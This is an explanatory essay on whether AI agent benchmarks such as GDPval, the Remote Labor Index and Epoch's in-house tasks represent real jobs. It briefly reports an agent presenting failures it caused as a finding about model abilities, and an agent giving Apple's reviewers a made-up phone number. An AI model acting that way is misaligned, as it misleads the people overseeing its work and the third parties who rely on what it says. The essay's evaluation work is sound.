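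FrontierCode also addresses one objection to METR's study by giving agents the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. In version 2.0, released in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These scores are not the share of patches that maintainers would merge. A run that fails a blocker scores zero and no run can score more than 100%, so Opus 5.5 must have met every blocker in at least 45.5% of its runs, and probably in more. This result can't be compared with METR's 23%, because the tasks are different and much harder.

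Version 2.0 puts more weight on requirements that the agent has to work out for itself. For example, a user may report a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a similar part, and a thorough agent should fix both. The eight models Cognition compared scored within 11 points of one another on version 1.1 and within 28 points on version 2.0. The new tasks also involve larger changes, so the stricter requirements may not be the only cause of the wider spread.

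*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) combines blockers with partial credit on 100 tasks from 87 projects. Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that chance could explain. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs. On Senior SWE-Bench (Snorkel AI, 2026), Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all had a "tasteful solve rate" of 34.7%. Each succeeded on 33 tasks, but only 13 of these were the same for all three, so a developer choosing among them would learn more from the results on individual tasks than from the tied scores.

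*SWE-Gate* (2026) uses one set of tests for the requested behaviour and another for requirements that reviewers had raised, such as compatibility with older code. Many patches passed the first set but failed the second. Separate results are useful because clearer instructions might fix poor compatibility, but an agent that can't find the bug needs a different remedy.

A written rubric applies the same requirements to every patch, but maintainers are less consistent. METR found that maintainers refused 32% of the human patches that their own projects had merged. A rubric's score therefore reflects its writer's standards, and another maintainer of the same project might accept different patches. A benchmark maker could measure how well a rubric predicts real decisions by giving the graded patches, without their scores, to maintainers who did not help write it.

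## How far the tasks represent real work

A benchmark's score describes only the tasks it includes, even if it grades every patch exactly as a maintainer would. A set of tasks is *representative* of a body of work if it contains each kind of work in roughly the right proportion and the tasks of each kind are about as hard as usual. An agent's pass rate on such a set would be a fair estimate of the share of that work the agent can do.

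Every task in a set can be realistic without the set being representative of the job. If the company with the bookkeeping test used photographs of its real invoices, each task would be realistic, but the set would still leave out writing letters to suppliers, which takes up most of the bookkeeper's day.

### From 80% of the tasks to 80% of the job

Suppose an agent passes 80% of a set of office tasks, and a manager concludes that it can do 80% of an office job. That conclusion needs four assumptions:

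- The tasks are a fair sample of the job.
- Success on separate tasks carries over to work whose parts depend on one another.
- Mistakes are cheap to find and put right.
- The agent does about as well on work that nobody can turn into a graded task.

Benchmark makers rarely draw tasks at random from real work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes how the makers of APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal work, used language models to make its tasks harder. Selecting hard tasks lowers scores, while selecting tasks that are easy to specify and grade probably raises them. Even a representative sample of tasks can mislead readers who want to know what share of working hours an agent can handle. An agent that passes four one-hour tasks and fails one 16-hour task has passed 80% of the tasks, but those tasks make up only 20% of the hours.

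A job can be much harder than the test when its tasks depend on each other, because the chance of failure grows with each step, as it does over the checkpoints in OSWorld 2.0. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success at each of ten steps finishes the whole job correctly only 11% of the time. Real agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, which would raise that figure. It also helps if failures are predictable, because a manager can give a person the fifth of the tasks that the agent always fails, whereas somebody has to check everything if the agent fails a different fifth each day.

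Checking takes time, and a simple formula shows when an agent is still worth using. Let *t* be the time a person needs for a task, *c* the time needed to check the agent's version and *p* the agent's success rate. If the person redoes every failed task from scratch,

human time per task = c + (1 − p)t

For a one-hour task with an 80% success rate and a 15-minute check, this comes to 27 minutes, which saves more than half the time. If the check takes 50 minutes, as it might for a contract, the total is 62 minutes and the agent saves no time. The formula also assumes that the check finds every mistake. If it misses one failure in ten, 2% of the finished work contains an undetected error. Such an error may do no harm in a meeting summary, but if each one sends $10,000 to the wrong supplier, the average loss is $200 per task.

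Work without a grader is the hardest to account for because it has no score. If a benchmark represents a share *g* of the job and the agent passes a share *s* of its tasks, the agent can do between *gs* and *gs* + (1 − *g*) of the job. For example, if the benchmark represents half the job and the agent scores 80%, it can do between 40% and 90% of the job. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not narrow this range.

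### Which occupations the tasks cover

*Coverage* is the range of work that a benchmark includes. It is weaker than representativeness, because a single task is enough to cover an occupation. For *OSWORLD 2.0*, XLANG measured coverage by assigning the benchmark's 108 tasks to families of occupations and to the major groups in the Standard Occupational Classification, the US government's list of jobs. It then used wage bills (the total pay of the people in an occupation) as a rough measure of each occupation's contribution to GDP. Document preparation had the largest share of the mapped value at 23.8%, followed by software and databases at 17.8% and finance and operations analysis at 16.3%.

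However, research and education, together with creative production, make up more than 40% of the tasks. The two classifications use different categories, so their figures can't be compared directly, but every task counts equally toward the benchmark's score, whatever the work is worth.

A tester could weight the results by each kind of work's share of the job. Suppose an agent passes 90% of document tasks and 30% of design tasks. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both, it scores 60%. For a job that is four fifths document work and one fifth design work, the better estimate is 78% (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%). Weighting can't help with kinds of work that the benchmark doesn't include.

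The wage mapping also doesn't convert a score into a share of the economy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% for that model on OSWorld 2.0. Even if the figure counted only full completions, it would not mean that the model could do 72.6% of the work those wages pay for. An accountant's salary also pays for meeting clients and handling disputes with the tax office, which a task about a purchase order form doesn't represent.

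OpenAI used labour statistics to choose the occupations in GDPval, its benchmark of office work, instead of writing the tasks first and mapping them to the statistics afterwards. It selected 44 occupations in which people do much of their work digitally, all from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, and experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. GDPval therefore has much broader coverage than most agent benchmarks, but an occupation with millions of workers has as many tasks as a small one. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* calls the set "still far from representative of the entire American workforce".

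In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue against choosing tasks by share of GDP. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where very capable models pay for themselves. Their benchmark therefore includes chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% when the benchmark was released. The disagreement is partly about which work the tasks should represent. An investor who wants to know where the next models will earn money has reason to prefer GDPx, but it would be of little use to a labour ministry planning for the whole workforce.

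Nearly all of these sets leave out physical work. GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, also leave out the conversation around a task. Brand and Burnham note that in all three the agent receives one fixed request and hands in one set of files, whereas a client or manager would usually discuss the goal and comment on drafts. The agent also doesn't have to consider the employer's wider policies or strategy, and the makers have removed confidential details from the data. The simulated workplaces described earlier restore some of the conversation. Work whose quality becomes clear only months later, such as hiring somebody or keeping a difficult client, is harder to include because a grader has nothing to inspect when the agent finishes.

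### Tasks from professionals and freelancers

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents all use professionals' work, but they obtain and grade it differently.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | OpenAI | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Mercor |
| Tasks | 1,320 | 240 | 480 |
| Source | Written by experts in 44 occupations | Past projects from the freelance site Upwork | Written by bankers, consultants and lawyers |
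| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare the result with a professional's | Experts compare the result with a professional's | A language model applies a list of criteria |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

In one GDPval task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote from a client's request and a price list. Experts compare the agent's version with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, which gives the 74% in the table. That score measures how often experts thought the model's work at least matched a professional's when all the necessary material was supplied, and doesn't cover finding out what the client wanted.

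Some GDPval tasks have also become easier over time. About 5% assume a date that has now passed. One asks for a forecast-style analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, but an agent with web access can look up what happened.

APEX-Agents gives the agent a folder with duplicate files and half-finished projects for other clients, so it has to find the relevant material first. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, compared with 30% in February. The benchmark has had a new version since its release, so better models may explain only part of the rise.

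The Remote Labor Index has the strongest claim to realism, because actual clients commissioned its projects, at an average price of about $600. One project was a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, which took the freelancer 60 hours. But reviewers must be able to judge the results by looking or listening, so the projects are mostly design, video, audio and similar work, which is a small part of the remote work that the name suggests.

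*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published by the Center for AI Safety in July 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. When the benchmark came out less than a year earlier, the best agent had done so on 2.5%. The increase, from 6 projects to 38, is too large to be chance, but part of it came from better conditions. The first agents had one hour per project and little suitable software, while the new ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times that of the other two.

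The Center for AI Safety also tested whether a model judge could replace the human reviewers. It adjusted the judge so that its scores for four older models matched the human average of 3.3%, then applied it to newer ones. The judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, more than twice the human reviewers' scores. In one example of how this can happen, a client wanted a rendered view of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured, which a reviewer could notice only by opening the 3D file.

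On these freelance projects, the agents' success rate did not fall as human working time rose. The agents failed at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but finished some long coding jobs in minutes. Human working time is therefore a poor predictor of which freelance projects an agent can do, even if it works reasonably well within software development.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten software tasks, such as correcting billing or moving customers to a new system, from private codebases that the company licensed from businesses. Private code protects against leaked solutions and adds company-specific rules, but ten tasks is a small sample. Eight combinations of model and agent software each attempted every task eight times. The best, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. If its eight attempts at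 a task always passed or failed together, the standard error of that score would be about 15 percentage points.

Computer Agent Arena, another XLANG project, lets users choose the tasks. A visitor describes a job, watches two unnamed agents attempt it on separate computers and votes for the better one. This brings in requests that benchmark authors might not have thought of. However, people who visit a website to compare agents may not ask for what they need at work, and a vote for one agent doesn't mean that it finished the job.

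### Epoch AI's test on its own work

An employer can avoid some of these sampling problems by testing agents on the work its own staff do. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher gave agents several tasks from his own job, and they failed all of them. The article Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from supplied data looked acceptable at first, but it had so many errors of style and fact that he would rather have started again.

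Epoch expanded this into a set of 11 tasks in October 2026. They cover graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each of six models received about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help. Staff graded the work against the criteria they would apply to a colleague's. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over.

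Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that these scores don't mean Epoch is 65% automated, because every result would have needed revision or deserved rejection. The models may also have met mostly the easier criteria. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the tested models so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models' abilities. An expert could spot the mistake, but someone who read only the finished write-up might believe the finding.

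In November, Epoch tested six models again, including newer versions of the two leaders. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

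The 17-point gap is striking because the two models score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. But in October, GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index and level with it on Epoch's tasks. A plausible explanation is that most benchmarks in such an index have clear answers, while Epoch's tasks depend more on judgement.

Chance may also explain some of it. If the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average gap over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 9 points (30 ÷ √11), so 17 points would be slightly less than two standard errors.

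Epoch's scores also depend on which tasks remain in the set. Before the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If the task had stayed in with a score of 100%, and every task counted equally, Fable 5.1 would have averaged about 68%. The results describe work that staff still do at one small research organisation with demanding standards. A firm that produces routine reports could get quite different results from the same models.

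### Whether agents make workers faster

An agent that never meets an employee's standard might still help the employee. METR tested this in 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 real issues from large open-source projects they knew well. For each issue, METR decided at random whether the developers could use AI tools. They took 19% longer on the issues where they could use AI, although they had expected the tools to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed the saving had been about 20%.

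That result concerns early-2025 tools and developers who already knew their code extremely well, so it doesn't show that AI slows down programmers in general. It does show that a good benchmark score or a satisfied user doesn't prove that AI saved time. The issues came from the developers' own lists of work, so they represent those developers' jobs better than almost any benchmark does.

METR's larger follow-up, published in February 2026, pointed towards a speed-up. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, although both margins of error included no change. METR considered these estimates unreliable because the sample had become unrepresentative. Some developers declined to take part because they might have to work without AI, and many participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore probably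 missed the tasks where AI helped most, so the true time saving was likely larger.

### Studying a few real tasks closely

Kapoor and colleagues propose *open-world evaluations* as a different remedy for the gap between benchmarks and real work. Researchers give an agent one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting with live services and real people. They may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA, and they study the record of its work in detail instead of calculating a pass rate. Evaluations can have these features to varying degrees. For example, Kapoor and colleagues include an experiment in which Anthropic had agents write a C compiler, even though the agents worked in a closed environment.

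For their own first test, the researchers asked an agent to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Besides writing the program, which was the easy part, the agent had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get through the review. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some login details. The researchers found in the logs that it had also given Apple's reviewers a made-up phone number. A benchmark that tested only the finished code would have missed both problems.

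The test cost about $1,000. Developing the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had finished its review. Agents may therefore be expensive to use for work that involves a lot of waiting.

Kapoor and colleagues want such tests to give early warning of what agents may soon do routinely, so the tests need to show what an agent can do at its best. They told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it because agents may soon be able to submit unwanted apps in large numbers. But a single success is weak evidence of reliability, since it is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%.

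Comparisons between agents are weaker still. Two agents that each succeed half the time will produce different results in half of all single-run comparisons, and an observer could easily mistake the lucky one for the better one. Repeating the test later doesn't solve this, because Apple may have changed its forms and the agent may find a published account of how an earlier agent succeeded. Teams may also give their agents different amounts of help. Kapoor and colleagues ask researchers to document every intervention, release the logs and report the costs. These measures make a result easier to check, but they don't make it comparable with another team's.

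### What benchmarks do better

Benchmarks cost much less per task than experiments like the C compiler, which cost about $20,000 for a single program. A full run of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects costs at most $12,000 at its usual cap of $50 per project, plus the reviewers' time. Running 240 tests at the iPhone app's price of $1,000 each would cost $240,000. A coding benchmark with automatic tests doesn't need reviewers for each run.

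Benchmark tasks are also repeatable, so a developer can run the same ones on last month's model and this month's, and another laboratory can check the result. Kapoor and colleagues cite the statistician David Donoho, who calls shared benchmarks the "secret sauce" of progress in machine learning over the past 50 years, because they give researchers the same target. A collection of one-off projects cannot provide that shared target.

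Many decisions require only a ranking, and a benchmark can rank agents correctly even if its scores are too high or its tasks are a poor sample of any job. The model judge for the Remote Labor Index greatly overstated the newest models' success, yet its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. Such a ranking may be enough for a developer choosing between an old and a new version of an agent, but it isn't enough for an employer deciding how many people to hire.
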